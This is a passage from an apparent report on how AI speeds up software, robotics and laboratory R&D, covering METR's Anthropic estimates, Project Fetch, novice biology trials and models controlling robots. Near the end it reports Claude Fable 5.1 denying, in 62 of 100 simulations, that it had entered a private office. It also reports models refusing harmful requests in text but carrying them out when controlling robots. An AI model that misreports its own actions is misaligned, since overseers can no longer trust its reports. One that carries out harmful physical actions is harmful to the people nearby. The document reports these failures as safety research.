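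Anthropic's estimates for research as a whole are much lower. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the company said in an August report that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The unpublished version of that report put the central estimate just below two. In September, the technical report on Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 (thezvi, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). So Claude was already writing most of Anthropic's code before the company would say publicly that AI had doubled the pace of its research.

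METR produced an outside estimate after spending 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining Anthropic's data and interviewing staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the central finding that, since October 2025, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this, and it tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If that share applies to the extra pace, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level, which is less than a doubling.

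The figure depends on how METR calculates it. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across different treatments of the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds two of METR's own reservations: the scores come from tasks whose results are easy to verify, and progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agrees that AI is speeding up the research but says that "it's hard to say exactly how much", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid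 Slowdown Calls* (2026).

Employees who used the company's best internal model reported in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, partly because they took little effort to answer and partly because a gain for one person is not a gain for the whole company. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. If METR's estimate is right, using 12 as the speed-up of research would be off by a factor of about six.

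Anthropic's figure of 1.9 still deserves weight. It means making a year's progress in about half the time, which is close to a project speed-up of 2, and an outside group has examined the data. It is far larger than the 30% rise in GitHub releases. Anthropic has unreleased models and staff who specialise in using them, so the figure may indicate what other software teams will achieve later. But it is based on test scores, which a company can raise without certifying, manufacturing or selling anything.

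### How much of robotics is ordinary software

A robotics project includes a good deal of ordinary programming, such as writing the driver for a new force sensor, converting the recordings into a usable format, building the simulated scene, coding the reward and plotting the results. In the gripper project, the optimiser, the simulator and the analysis of 6,646 designs were all software. The evidence from programmers applies almost directly to such work, and the more favourable findings are probably the relevant ones, because much research code is new and small.

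The benefit to the whole project can still be modest. Suppose ordinary programming takes up 30% of a robotics project's calendar time and becomes 1.46 times as fast, the main estimate from He and colleagues. The bottleneck formula then gives a speed-up of 1.10 times for the whole project.

Programming a robot arm involves both software and physical work. An agent can write the program, check that it runs and try it in simulation, as with any other software. But whether the program works on the real arm can depend on friction, lighting, a loose cable or the exact position of a cup, so it also has to be tested there.

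Instant software tests are especially useful to coding agents, which improve their work by trying things. Grippers take much longer to test. If one real grasp takes two minutes, including the time for a person to put the object back, a 30-grasp test takes an hour per gripper. Testing all 37 grippers would take 37 hours, and a changed design would have to be printed before it could be tested. An agent that usually succeeds by its hundredth attempt is therefore very useful for code but almost useless for grippers, unless a simulator can replace most of the real attempts.

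Copies of software are also free and identical. A team can run a thousand copies of a program at once to find the best settings, then send them to every customer. By contrast, two robot grippers printed from the same file differ slightly, and wear makes them differ more. A lab with one robot arm has to test grippers one at a time, and the results may not hold on another arm.

Software also offers more training data than physical engineering. Language models have learned from vast amounts of public code, much of it with a record of bugs and their fixes. The largest robot datasets are tiny by comparison. Workshops tend to lose the most useful information, because an engineer who scraps a cracked bracket seldom writes down why it cracked. A model can therefore learn the finished design from published drawings, but not the failures that led to it.

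Mistakes in software are also easier to undo than mistakes in hardware. The company that He and colleagues studied could let machines review most of its code partly because developers can reverse a bad change. If a circuit board is faulty, the team has to order another and wait for it, and a faulty motion command can break a robot arm. Hardware teams will probably keep human checks for longer, so review could limit them more than it limits programmers.

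Robotics has some advantages over the software work in METR's first trial. A camera can record whether a gripper holds or drops an object, whereas the developers in the trial had to satisfy high standards that were partly unwritten. Engineers also often work with unfamiliar equipment, where Becker and colleagues would expect AI to help more.

Demirer and colleagues also show in their model that a given gain raises final output more when it comes closer to the end of the chain. For hardware, this suggests that a device that resets the object after each grasp could be worth more than an agent that doubles the speed of programming, even if the device used no AI. They warn that their estimates may not carry over to other fields, since software is by far the most advanced use of generative AI.

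### Whether hardware follows at a fixed interval

If hardware followed software by a steady number of years, a forecaster could predict hardware progress by shifting the software record forward. This idea has some support because the same language models serve both fields, so a better model helps both. Software tools also arrived in a clear order. GitHub launched its autocomplete tool in June 2022, agents that work alongside developers spread from early 2025, and GitHub introduced an agent that works alone in May 2025. Each step gave the AI more access to its working environment and to the results of its own actions. Laboratory and factory equipment is now beginning to get similar connections. On this view, AI will take on hardware tasks in order of their resemblance to software, starting with drivers, then simulation, and finally bench work.

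The starting date for measuring the lag is unclear, however. Earlier field experiments, which Demirer and colleagues cite, found gains of roughly 26% from autocomplete, which would put the start in about 2022. But METR found a slowdown in the first half of 2025, and the company with the doubling target didn't reach it until April 2026. Use of new apps shows no gain yet. If robotics reached a comparable milestone in 2029, the lag would be about seven years from the autocomplete gains or three from the company's doubling, and it couldn't be calculated from app use.

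The delay also has different causes at different stages. For driver code, it may already be close to zero, because the agents that write other software can also write drivers. For skilled bench work, it depends on robot data and on how well models perceive the physical world. The concept of a delay does not apply to an endurance test, because the test's length is fixed.

These delays may not shrink at the same rate. If AI companies now make two years of progress in one, any part of the lag that depends on better models should shrink in calendar time. The part that depends on building test rigs, ordering parts or waiting for a certificate would stay about as long. A lag measured on programming tasks in 2026 could therefore be too long for simulation work and far too short for a certified robot. The order of arrival seems a reasonable guide, but no single lag applies to all hardware.

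Researchers could measure the lag for particular tasks by giving the same teams a programming job and a bench job, with and without AI, and repeating the trial every year with new models. If the bench job reached a speed-up of 1.5 two years after the programming job did, the lag for that pair would be two years. A similar lag for a second pair of jobs would be the first real evidence that the lag is predictable.

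## Trials of AI help with robots and laboratory work

Two experiments from the summer of 2025 allow a rough comparison of AI help with programming and with bench work. One was Project Fetch, the robot-dog experiment. In the other, beginners did biology experiments by hand, and about as many completed the main assignment with AI as without it. Nobody has yet repeated both kinds of trial every year with new models.

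### A day with a robot dog

In August 2025, Anthropic ran Project Fetch with eight of its own researchers and engineers, none of whom had much experience with robots. It randomly divided them into two teams of four and gave each team a day to get a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball. One team could use Claude Opus 4.1, then the company's most advanced model, while the other had the internet but no AI.

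The teams began by driving the robot with the manufacturer's controller to get used to it. Then, without the controller, they had to connect their own computers to the robot, read its camera and its lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser light), and write a program for steering it to the ball and back. Finally, the robot had to find and fetch the ball with nobody steering, which required software to track its position and recognise the ball.

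Anthropic counted eight tasks. The team with Claude completed seven and the team without it completed six. Neither completed the last task, which was to have the robot fetch the ball by itself. On the four programming tasks that both teams finished, the team with Claude took 181 minutes and the other team took 361, a task speed-up of almost exactly 2.

Most of the AI team's advantage came from connecting to the robot. There are several ways to do it, and some of the instructions online are wrong. The team without AI believed a false claim, gave up on the easiest method and still had no connection at lunchtime. The organisers eventually gave that team a hint, so the measured gap is probably smaller than it would have been without the hint. The lidar caused more trouble. One member of the team worked on it until near the end of the day while the others moved on, so the 361 minutes may count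 some of the same hours twice.

The team without Claude was faster at two tasks. It wrote its steering program sooner, but the program showed the driver only occasional still pictures, while the other team's showed live video and was much easier to use. The completion times don't reflect that difference. The team without Claude also worked out how to track the robot's position sooner. The team with Claude had several people trying different methods at once, and one of them had a nearly correct answer in about the same time, with the coordinates flipped. The team switched to a colleague's method instead of flipping them back. That method failed, and the team only later returned to fix the first one.

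The team had nine times as much code as the other team, which may have contributed to its side projects. One was a controller that took commands in plain English, including a command to do push-ups.

With one team in each condition, luck can easily look like an effect of AI. In the first phase, the team with Claude was faster without using Claude, because it happened to receive the only standalone controller and the other team had to download a phone app. The participants were also unusual in that they all used Claude every day at work, and some of those who lost access said their coding felt less sharp than it used to. Anthropic expects a narrower gap among people less familiar with AI, who would need time to learn the tool and wouldn't miss it if they were in the team without it.

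### Claude without the team

Before the event, Anthropic tested whether Opus 4.1 could do the job alone, but it got stuck connecting to the robot, as the team without AI did. In June 2026, Anthropic reported a second attempt, with Claude Opus 4.7. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, typed the opening instruction, approved commands and let the model move on to each new task. The model did the rest through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic ran the sequence three times.

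| | Team without AI | Team with Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.7 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four tasks that both teams finished | 361 minutes | 181 minutes | 9 minutes 35 seconds |
| The same four tasks and detecting the ball | not finished | 264 minutes | 12 minutes 7 seconds |
| Lines of code | 1,136 | 10,309 | 1,045 |

Anthropic describes the 2026 model, working alone, as "about 20 times faster than the fastest human team". The exact ratio is 18.9 on the four tasks and 21.8 on the five. The fastest human team had used Claude, so this compares the 2026 model with four beginners using a 2025 model. On the four tasks, the 2026 model was 37.7 times faster than the beginners without AI.

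None of these ratios uses an experienced roboticist as the baseline. The teams spent much of their time finding out how the robot worked, which someone who had used it before would already know. If such a person needed an hour for the four tasks (Anthropic didn't measure this), Claude would be about six times as fast.

The ratio also excludes the task Claude failed. Claude could move the robot behind the ball and knock the ball towards the starting point, but with too little control to get it there. After some practice, people driving the robot by hand could do this by watching the ball drift and adjusting the next push. The task therefore calls for this kind of closed-loop control. One of Anthropic's researchers, who had more robotics experience than the volunteers, wrote a program that fetched the ball automatically. Anthropic thinks Claude could very likely do the same with more time and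 better supporting software, but its trials don't show this.

None of the tasks involved low-level control, such as creating a policy for the motors. Anthropic also left out the two tasks in which a person drove the robot, though it confirmed that Claude's steering program worked.

For an R&D forecast, the amount of time saved matters as much as the speedup ratio. A laboratory that buys a new robot has to connect to it only once. If that takes a beginner six hours and Claude ten minutes, using Claude shortens a project of 100 eight-hour days by less than 1%. The benefit would be larger for a laboratory that changes equipment every week, or for someone who would otherwise have given up.

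Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a rerun with a newer model. Its next experiment of this kind, *Project Pilot* with Andon Labs, used a flying drone.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

There was good reason to expect AI to help laboratory beginners too. One of the trial's researchers writes in a post for METR (2026) that OpenAI's o3 model had already outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But earlier hands-on tests, including a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), had involved at most ten people.

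*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, run with the research organisation Active Site. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little laboratory experience and attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Of these, 77 chosen at random could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 could use only the internet. The trial assessed a biosecurity risk, so its five tasks represented parts of the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants worked without a teacher. The assessors did not know which group a sample came from.

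The main outcome, registered in advance, was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was therefore 0.79 times the rate without it, with a confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. This result is consistent with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and the experts and experienced forecasters in a companion survey expected 12% and 27%. At the rate the internet group achieved, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is therefore good evidence against the large benefit they had planned for, but weak evidence that AI made no difference.

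In cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), 68.8% of participants succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. The group with AI also succeeded about six days sooner on average. But participants could work on several tasks at once, so Hong and colleagues treat this as a sign of general efficiency, not as a measure of the speed of cell culture itself. They found no clear difference in success or speed on the other tasks.

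After seeing these results, the researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model to get a less noisy estimate. For a typical task of this kind, the estimated success rate with AI is 1.42 times the rate without it. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, and the estimated probability of any benefit is 85.5%. The 1.42 figure can't be used as k in the bottleneck formula because it is a ratio of success rates, not of times. If 20% of beginners would finish a task unaided, it implies that about 28% would finish with AI.

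The clearest sign of a benefit was partial progress. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The estimated probability that AI helped people get further ranged from 81% to 96%, depending on the task. The AI group did worse on the remaining step, which was completing one of the core tasks.

### Why the results differ

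The age of the models explains little of the difference between the two 2025 experiments. The laboratory group started in June with slightly older models and received Opus 4.1, the model used in the robot trial, only in the laboratory trial's last week. Age matters far more in a comparison with Opus 4.7, because setting "20 times faster" beside 5.2% and 6.6% compares AI systems from different years. No repeat of the laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published.

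A more obvious explanation is that the robot tasks consisted of writing code. When Claude wrote a working program, the robot moved, and nobody needed manual skill. In the laboratory, an AI could describe a technique, but the novice had to carry it out. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations may convey such techniques better than text.

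Tests done entirely on a computer seem to support this explanation. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave beginners written questions, multiple-choice tests and coding tasks in biology. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with laboratory work. But a beginner who copies a model's answer to a multiple-choice question gets the model's score, so this figure may mainly measure how good the model is.

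Some of the laboratory results also don't fit the idea that AI helps more with code than with manual work. AI helped most with cell culture, which depends heavily on manual technique. It helped less with molecular cloning, the assembly of pieces of DNA, although much of the difficulty there was in analysis done at a screen. Participants with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials, so their requests were correct only about as often as those of participants without AI.

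How soon a mistake shows may matter as much as whether the work is manual. A failed connection to a robot is obvious at once, but a beginner who trusts a wrong choice of material may not find out until after days of work, and may then blame their own technique. Hong and colleagues make the related point that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next.

Familiarity with AI probably contributed as well. The robot programmers worked for an AI company and used its model daily. The laboratory participants had a four-hour training course, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image for it to analyse. Yet within the AI group, heavier users were not significantly more successful at cell culture, and prior experience with AI made no clear difference either. Skill with AI may still matter, since people can use it heavily without asking good questions.

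The two experiments' results look further apart than they are because they measured different things. The robot trial's main outcome was the time spent on tasks that both teams completed, while the laboratory trial's was the share of people who completed a whole sequence of tasks. Both robot teams would have scored zero on completion of the whole sequence, and the laboratory trial also found a time saving, with AI shortening the time to success in cell culture by six days. In both experiments AI helped people make progress, but there is no good evidence that it helped more of them complete the whole sequence.

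### People who already know the equipment

Beginners do not represent the staff of a robotics company well. *Beyond the Desk* (2026) points out that most research on AI help for professionals covers desk work. However, a small study of experienced robot engineers appeared in October.

Fares and Herbold (2026), in *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?*, observed four engineers at AKE Technologies, a German company that programs industrial robots for factories. They had 7 to 14 years' experience with the software they used to simulate the robots. They worked on realistic tasks, such as adapting an old program, finding planted errors and reversing a robot's path. On each of two days, eight weeks apart, they did three tasks with a coding agent and three without, and on the second day they swapped which kinds of task they did with the agent. One engineer missed the second day.

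The engineers finished 4 of 21 tasks within the time limit with the agent and 14 of 21 without it. Their solutions also worked less well with the agent, scoring an average of 1.7 out of 5 on the first day and 1.8 on the second, compared with 2.3 on both days without it. Three of the four tasks they finished with the agent were of the same kind and required writing many similar movement routines between a set of positions. Because the engineers had to stop at the time limit, nobody knows how long the unfinished tasks would have taken, so a task speed-up can't be calculated from the study.

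The agent was far from the best available. AKE's customers don't allow their data to leave the company, so the researchers ran Claude Code on a single local processor with GPT-OSS 120B, a 2025 open-weight model (one that anybody can download). The model could read the code but couldn't watch the simulated robot move, as the engineers normally do to check their work. A stronger model with access to the simulator might have done much better. But confidentiality will limit other companies too, so a forecaster can't assume that every engineering team will use the strongest model as soon as it appears.

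The way the engineers used the agent made things worse. Its first answers were often a good start, but they then asked it to make every change, even adding a comma. It repeatedly rewrote large parts of the program, and as the conversations grew long, it lost track of correct code. The engineer with the most AI experience achieved two of the four successes, while the one who rarely or never used AI had none, despite ten years of using the simulation software.

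Fares and Herbold describe this as a case study and make no causal claim. The team leader who scored the solutions knew which ones involved AI, and the researchers changed the agent's set-up between the two days. Still, the engineers' opinions resemble those in METR's first programming trial. On the second day, the three engineers who took part finished one of nine tasks with the agent. Afterwards, their average rating for whether it speeds up development was 3.33, on a scale where 3 is neutral.

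The results may differ from Project Fetch's partly because Claude helped most there when beginners had to set up an unfamiliar connection, while AKE's engineers already knew their robots and the programming language. Gains measured on beginners could therefore overstate how much AI helps a professional laboratory, except when its engineers use new equipment or work outside their specialty.

MIT's *Can AI build a jet engine?* (2026) describes a student competition held there that year, in which seven teams with 31 undergraduates in total had four weeks to design and build a small jet engine, with almost unlimited use of leading AI models. Two teams reached the stage of testing a complete engine. One had used AI heavily to compare designs, and its combustor (the part that burns the fuel) lit at the first attempt, but its engine test ended early when the rotor jammed against the casing. The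 winning team's engine produced thrust. That team had resisted using AI throughout, but it also had more relevant experience.

Manufacturing was the slowest part of the work, a bottleneck that faster design does not remove. AI searches found suppliers, but they weren't interested in meeting the students' schedule, and the parts came from companies where the students had personal relationships. Zolti Spakovszky, who directs MIT's Gas Turbine Laboratory, concludes that AI can substantially accelerate this kind of engineering. The competition can't test that claim, because no team had to work without AI.

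No randomised trial appears to have compared experienced hardware engineers with and without access to AI. A registered trial, *Incentive Structures for AI Technology Adoption*, comes close. It involves engineering teams at a large manufacturer and a tool that helps with code, interface design and hardware configuration, but it randomises incentives to try the tool rather than access to it. If the incentives lead some teams to use the tool much more than others, the data could still be used to estimate the tool's effect.

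R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them* cites a spring 2026 survey of 300 industry leaders by the Pistoia Alliance. In the survey, 54% saw AI delivering value in regulatory submissions and reporting, 13% in automating workflows and experiments, and 1% in hands-on laboratory work. The published shares add up to less than 100%, so respondents may have had to choose one area. If so, only 1% put laboratory work first, but others may also have seen value there.

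### From helping people to working alone

Anthropic concludes from its robot dog trials that "uplift often precedes autonomy". AI first helps people with a task, then people help AI with it, and eventually AI does most of it alone. Anthropic says it has seen the same progression in cybersecurity. If the pattern is reliable, uplift studies give early warning of what AI will soon do without help.

AI could plausibly help people with a task before it can do the task alone, because the chance of an error grows with the number of steps. Suppose a task has ten steps and an AI gets each one right 90% of the time. Working alone, it would complete the task without an error in about 35% of attempts (0.9¹⁰), but it may still be very useful with a person to catch its errors. If its success rate on each step rose to 99%, it would complete the task alone about 90% of the time, leaving the person little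 to do.

Connecting to the robot followed this order. In August 2025, Opus 4.1 couldn't do it alone but helped a team do it faster. By June 2026, Opus 4.7 did it alone. The change took at most ten months. It may have taken less time, because Anthropic has not reported testing the models released in between.

Two other tasks in the same experiment don't fit so well. In 2025 the team with Claude was slower at writing the steering program and at tracking the robot's position, which on a strict reading means no uplift in speed. Yet in 2026 Claude did each task at least ten times as fast as people had. With only two teams, the slower times may have been bad luck, and people, not Claude, chose to abandon a nearly finished solution. A forecaster who took the lack of a speed-up as a sign that autonomy was far off would still have been wrong.

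The study of AKE's engineers gives another reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions when a trial finds no benefit from AI. Part of the problem was how the engineers and the agent worked together, including the many small requests that made the agent rewrite good code. An agent that could test its own programs in the simulator might avoid that problem by working alone, and so might do a task autonomously without ever having made an expert faster at it.

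AI may also help people with manual work long before it can do that work on its own. It seems to have helped beginners keep cells alive, but a language model would need machines to handle the cells itself. How soon a laboratory has those machines depends on cost and engineering as well as on the model.

Fetching the ball would be a useful test of the pattern. Neither team did it in 2025, and Claude didn't do it alone in 2026, but an experienced researcher did. Anthropic could time several such researchers on the task with and without Claude. If those with Claude were clearly faster, the pattern would suggest that Claude will later do the task alone. The only evidence for how long that might take would be the ten months it took for the connection.

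## Tests of AI models operating robots alone

Opus 4.7 worked through the robot-dog tasks alone by writing programs that the robot ran. In other 2026 studies, general-purpose models also operated robots without a human partner, and in some the model chose every movement. The results depended heavily on how much of the robot's control the model had to handle.

### From motor commands to general directions

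In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models from five companies, including several versions of Claude. Most of the robots were simulated. They ranged from simple systems, such as a pendulum to balance, to an arm, a four-legged robot with 12 joints and a humanoid with 29. The researchers also let some models steer a real four-legged robot around an office.

A model could work at several levels. At the lowest, it set the force in each joint at every step. Higher up, it wrote a program to set those forces, or used reinforcement learning to train a policy to set them. At the highest level, it gave directions to a pretrained policy. For example, it might tell the four-legged robot to go forward or turn left, and the policy would move the legs.

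| What the model did | Robot | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Set joint forces | Four-legged | Kept its balance but could not stand up |
| Wrote a control program | Four-legged | Balanced for nearly two seconds |
| Any method without a ready-made policy | Humanoid | Never stood up from the floor |
| Chose each movement of the gripper | Arm | Completed 5.5% of kitchen tasks |
| Directed a ready-made walking policy | Four-legged | Scored 54 out of 100 on navigation |

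The models were far too slow to set joint forces in real time. A legged robot needs about 83 commands a second, and a model took between 2.5 and 5 seconds to produce one. Berman and colleagues paused the simulation while the model computed each command, so the low-level scores for legged robots are estimates of what the same models could do if they ran much faster.

The researchers left the clock running during the kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove, because an arm bolted to a table doesn't fall over while it waits. Each model made 200 attempts. Newer models were more likely to reach and grasp the right object, but even the best, Claude Mythos Preview, rarely finished a task, partly because of trouble locating objects. On ten of the tasks, the researchers added a cursor that the model could place on the camera image to identify what was there and how far away it was, and Mythos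 Preview's success rate rose from 6% to 32%.

The models succeeded much more often when they worked with MolmoAct, a specialised vision-language-action model that proposed each movement for the general model to accept or change. But every pair did worse than MolmoAct alone. Mythos Preview did worse than two older Claude models because it overrode sound movements too often. On three new tasks that MolmoAct could not complete, however, Mythos Preview was the only model to solve a significant share.

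Tests on the real robot exposed problems with vision and memory. No model could steer it through one loop of the office corridors, even with many kinds of help. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 judged that a small rubbish bin was out of the way, but the robot caught a leg on it and dragged it for a couple of metres.

### A drone in an office

In Project Pilot, Anthropic and Andon Labs tested whether models could write the software for a small drone to find and follow a designated person indoors. Andon Labs split the job into five simulated tasks to make a benchmark called Drone-Bench. The software has to build a map of the office from video, work out where the drone is on the map, fly between rooms, detect the person and follow them.

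The human baseline came from Andon Labs staff working with coding agents. The staff are AI experts but not full-time roboticists, so the baseline is closer to what a capable small team can do with current tools than to the limit of human skill.

Andon Labs ran 15 models from three companies, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.6 Sol, and newer models generally got further on every task. By July 2026 the best model, Claude Fable 5, had passed the baseline on four of the five tasks. The best score on the other task, building the map, was about 47% of the baseline. Fable 5's software then flew the real drone. It detected and followed the person better than the baseline software did, but it could not get the drone from room to room. Because of errors in the map, it flew the drone into a wall it had identified as a doorway.

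GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that OpenAI released in September 2026, beat the human baseline at least once on each of the five tasks.

Beating the baseline in the best of several attempts is much easier than beating it in a typical attempt. A model that beats the baseline in 15% of attempts has an 80% chance of doing so at least once in ten. The best attempts at different tasks also come from different runs. If success on one task were independent of success on the others, this model would beat the baseline on all five tasks in about one flight in 13,000.

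Fable 5's best runs passed the baseline on four tasks, but its average run passed only three. Anthropic and Andon Labs estimate that average runs trail the best runs by about six months. If the same gap applied to Astra's result, models would typically pass all five tasks around March 2027. The estimate comes from one benchmark with a single office layout, slow drones and few people, so it could easily be wrong for other machines.

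The best of a model's attempts is a fair measure for some development work, because an engineer can score ten programs in a simulator and keep the best one. If a drone will fly unattended, however, the model's typical attempt has to be good.

### General models against specialised policies

Astra also did surprisingly well at moving objects with robot arms. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested it on RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 simulated tasks, with 50 attempts at each. Astra chose where the grippers should go, and ordinary software worked out the joint angles. Its average success rate was 22.48%, higher than all 40 specialised policies on the public leaderboard. The best of those, DM0.5, averaged 19.34%.

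The two did well at different things:

| Kind of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | 31.00% | 2.08% |
| Generalisation | 30.50% | 10.95% |
| Memory | 38.67% | 47.44% |
| Long sequences | 8.25% | 19.50% |
| Precision | 4.00% | 16.75% |

Astra aligned blocks correctly in half of its attempts, while none of the specialised policies ever did. But Astra built a tower in only 2% of attempts, compared with 78.7% for the best specialised policy. In one attempt, the arm knocked over the tower while reaching for the next block.

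Astra had one advantage in the comparison, because its instructions described each task and its scoring stages, and the specialised policies did not have this information. That can't explain the whole result, since OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 had the same information and averaged 0.88%. A forecaster extrapolating from the older models would probably have expected very little from Astra. According to *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026), a second report, by Yang and colleagues at NVIDIA, also found that Astra beat the best vision-language-action models.

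Later tests of Astra on RoboDojo gave very different scores. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports 26.92%. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports 81.9%, but in that test Astra was given demonstrations of each task beforehand and allowed ten times the usual number of steps. The extra steps roughly tripled its success rate because it could detect a failed movement and try again.

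Retrying is much harder on a real robot, where a failed movement can break something. Zhang and colleagues report that unsafe actions damaged equipment in their hardware tests. The team that measured 81.9% also tried Astra on eight real robot set-ups and found that taking more steps no longer easily raised its success rate, because of safety rules, mechanical limits and the need to act in real time. In real-robot tests by Zhou and colleagues, Astra reliably picked things up and put them down, but it succeeded in only 40% of attempts overall and failed some tasks every time. In their simulated test of movements that combine turning with exact alignment, it succeeded in 11.1% of attempts.

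General models can beat a specialised one on real hardware. Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* describes a safety test by Robocurve, a company that measures what robots can do, whose instructions included putting a screwdriver into a toaster. Astra completed 60 of the 97 tasks it attempted, Claude Fable 5.1 completed 34 of 80, and MolmoAct2, a specialised model, completed 6 of 71. The original MolmoAct had beaten every general model on the kitchen tasks, but those tasks were already familiar to it. On unfamiliar work, a general model's broader knowledge may be more useful than training on robot data.

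Speed is a serious weakness. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), from the robotics company Galbot, describes a 30-second run of a simulated walking robot that needed 250 calls to Astra, averaging 39.86 seconds each. The simulator paused during each call, so the run took about two hours and 46 minutes in real time.

One way round this is to have a fast specialised policy propose movements and Astra check them. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports that this worked substantially better than Astra alone, though the frequent checks were expensive. *VICTR* (2026), which includes a small trial of Astra on real robot arms, also finds that Astra is a capable planner but that specialised policies are still better at physical execution. The combination's results are therefore a better guide to what a laboratory could use soon than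 the results of either kind of model alone.

### Written answers and simulated robots

In December 2026, Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested the five latest generally available Claude models in six everyday scenarios, both as written hypotheticals and as simulations in which the models controlled a robot. The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless in the hypotheticals, but in the simulations they often failed to understand their surroundings and behaved much worse. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the scenarios to expose failures, so this rate is not an estimate of how often it would happen in a home.

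Poor perception only partly explains why models act unsafely when they control robots. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) gave seven models the same harmful requests in two settings, which differed only in whether the model responded in text or controlled a simulated two-armed robot. The models refused 73% of the requests in text but only 18% to 25% when controlling the robot, even when the researchers told them what the objects were. In some runs, a model recognised the danger and acted anyway. *SayDo* (2026) also found that models mostly notice the hazard, and reported large differences between text and robot control for open-weight models.

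Refusal rates in simulation predicted those on the physical robot much better than refusal rates in text did. Six models that chose gripper movements refused 19% of the time in simulation and 18% on the physical robot. The rates were further apart for three models that set joint angles, at 31% in simulation and 41% on the robot.

These studies measured safety, and engineering skill might carry over from text to robots better than refusals do. But in biology, there is a similar gap between performance on written questions and performance in laboratory work. A forecaster should therefore give more weight to a simulated trial of a bench task than to a high score on an engineering exam.

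A model's account of its own work may also be unreliable. In 62 of 100 simulations, Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office although it knew or suspected it had. A laboratory that let a model run its tests would need an independent record from cameras and sensors, because a false report of a successful test could misdirect the next redesign.

### Operating a machine and developing one

Developing a robot includes operating it, mainly during testing. If each grasp took two minutes and a person reset the object each time, the gripper project's 1,110 real grasps would take almost five working days. A model that could reset the object itself could work overnight and finish in about a day and a half.

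That saving depends on the model resetting the object reliably. If it failed 5% of the time, it would fail about 55 times, and any failure at night could stop the tests until morning. The object also has to go back in exactly the right place, and precision was Astra's weakest category on RoboDojo.

Development also requires finding out why something failed and deciding what to change. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports that Astra often struggled to tell whether a physical task had succeeded or why it had failed. Without demonstrations, it also struggled to work out how unfamiliar objects and mechanisms operate. These are serious weaknesses for engineering work such as finding out why a new gripper drops one object in ten.

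The models are better at writing software for a machine than at moving it themselves, and writing that software is real development work. In the *VICTR* trial, Astra began by writing a program to connect to the arms, send them commands and stop them safely. In Berman and colleagues' toy tasks, newer models' first attempts were mostly no better than older models', but the newer models improved much more after seeing what went wrong. Engineers also learn from failed attempts, but a physical test usually costs much more than an attempt at balancing a simulated pendulum. In a test that required planning a whole walking route in advance, Mythos Preview did well on an easy course after one practice run but never completed a harder course, even after twenty.

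A model doesn't need to be good at operating robots to help develop them. Engineers can design robot hands without being able to steer every finger joint, and the policy that builds the best tower can't redesign a gripper. A model that operates robots clumsily could still save months through better designs, while a skilled operator might save only the hours that people now spend running tests. None of these studies let a model change the robot's hardware, so they provide evidence about the programming and testing shares of p, the part of a project that AI speeds up, but little evidence about redesign.

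## AI agents that train robots in simulation

In the tests by Berman and colleagues, language models made real progress with a four-legged robot only when they could direct a walking policy that had already been trained. Most of the work of training such a policy consists of writing code, running it in a simulator and studying the results, so a coding agent can attempt it without a robot.

### How a robot learns to walk

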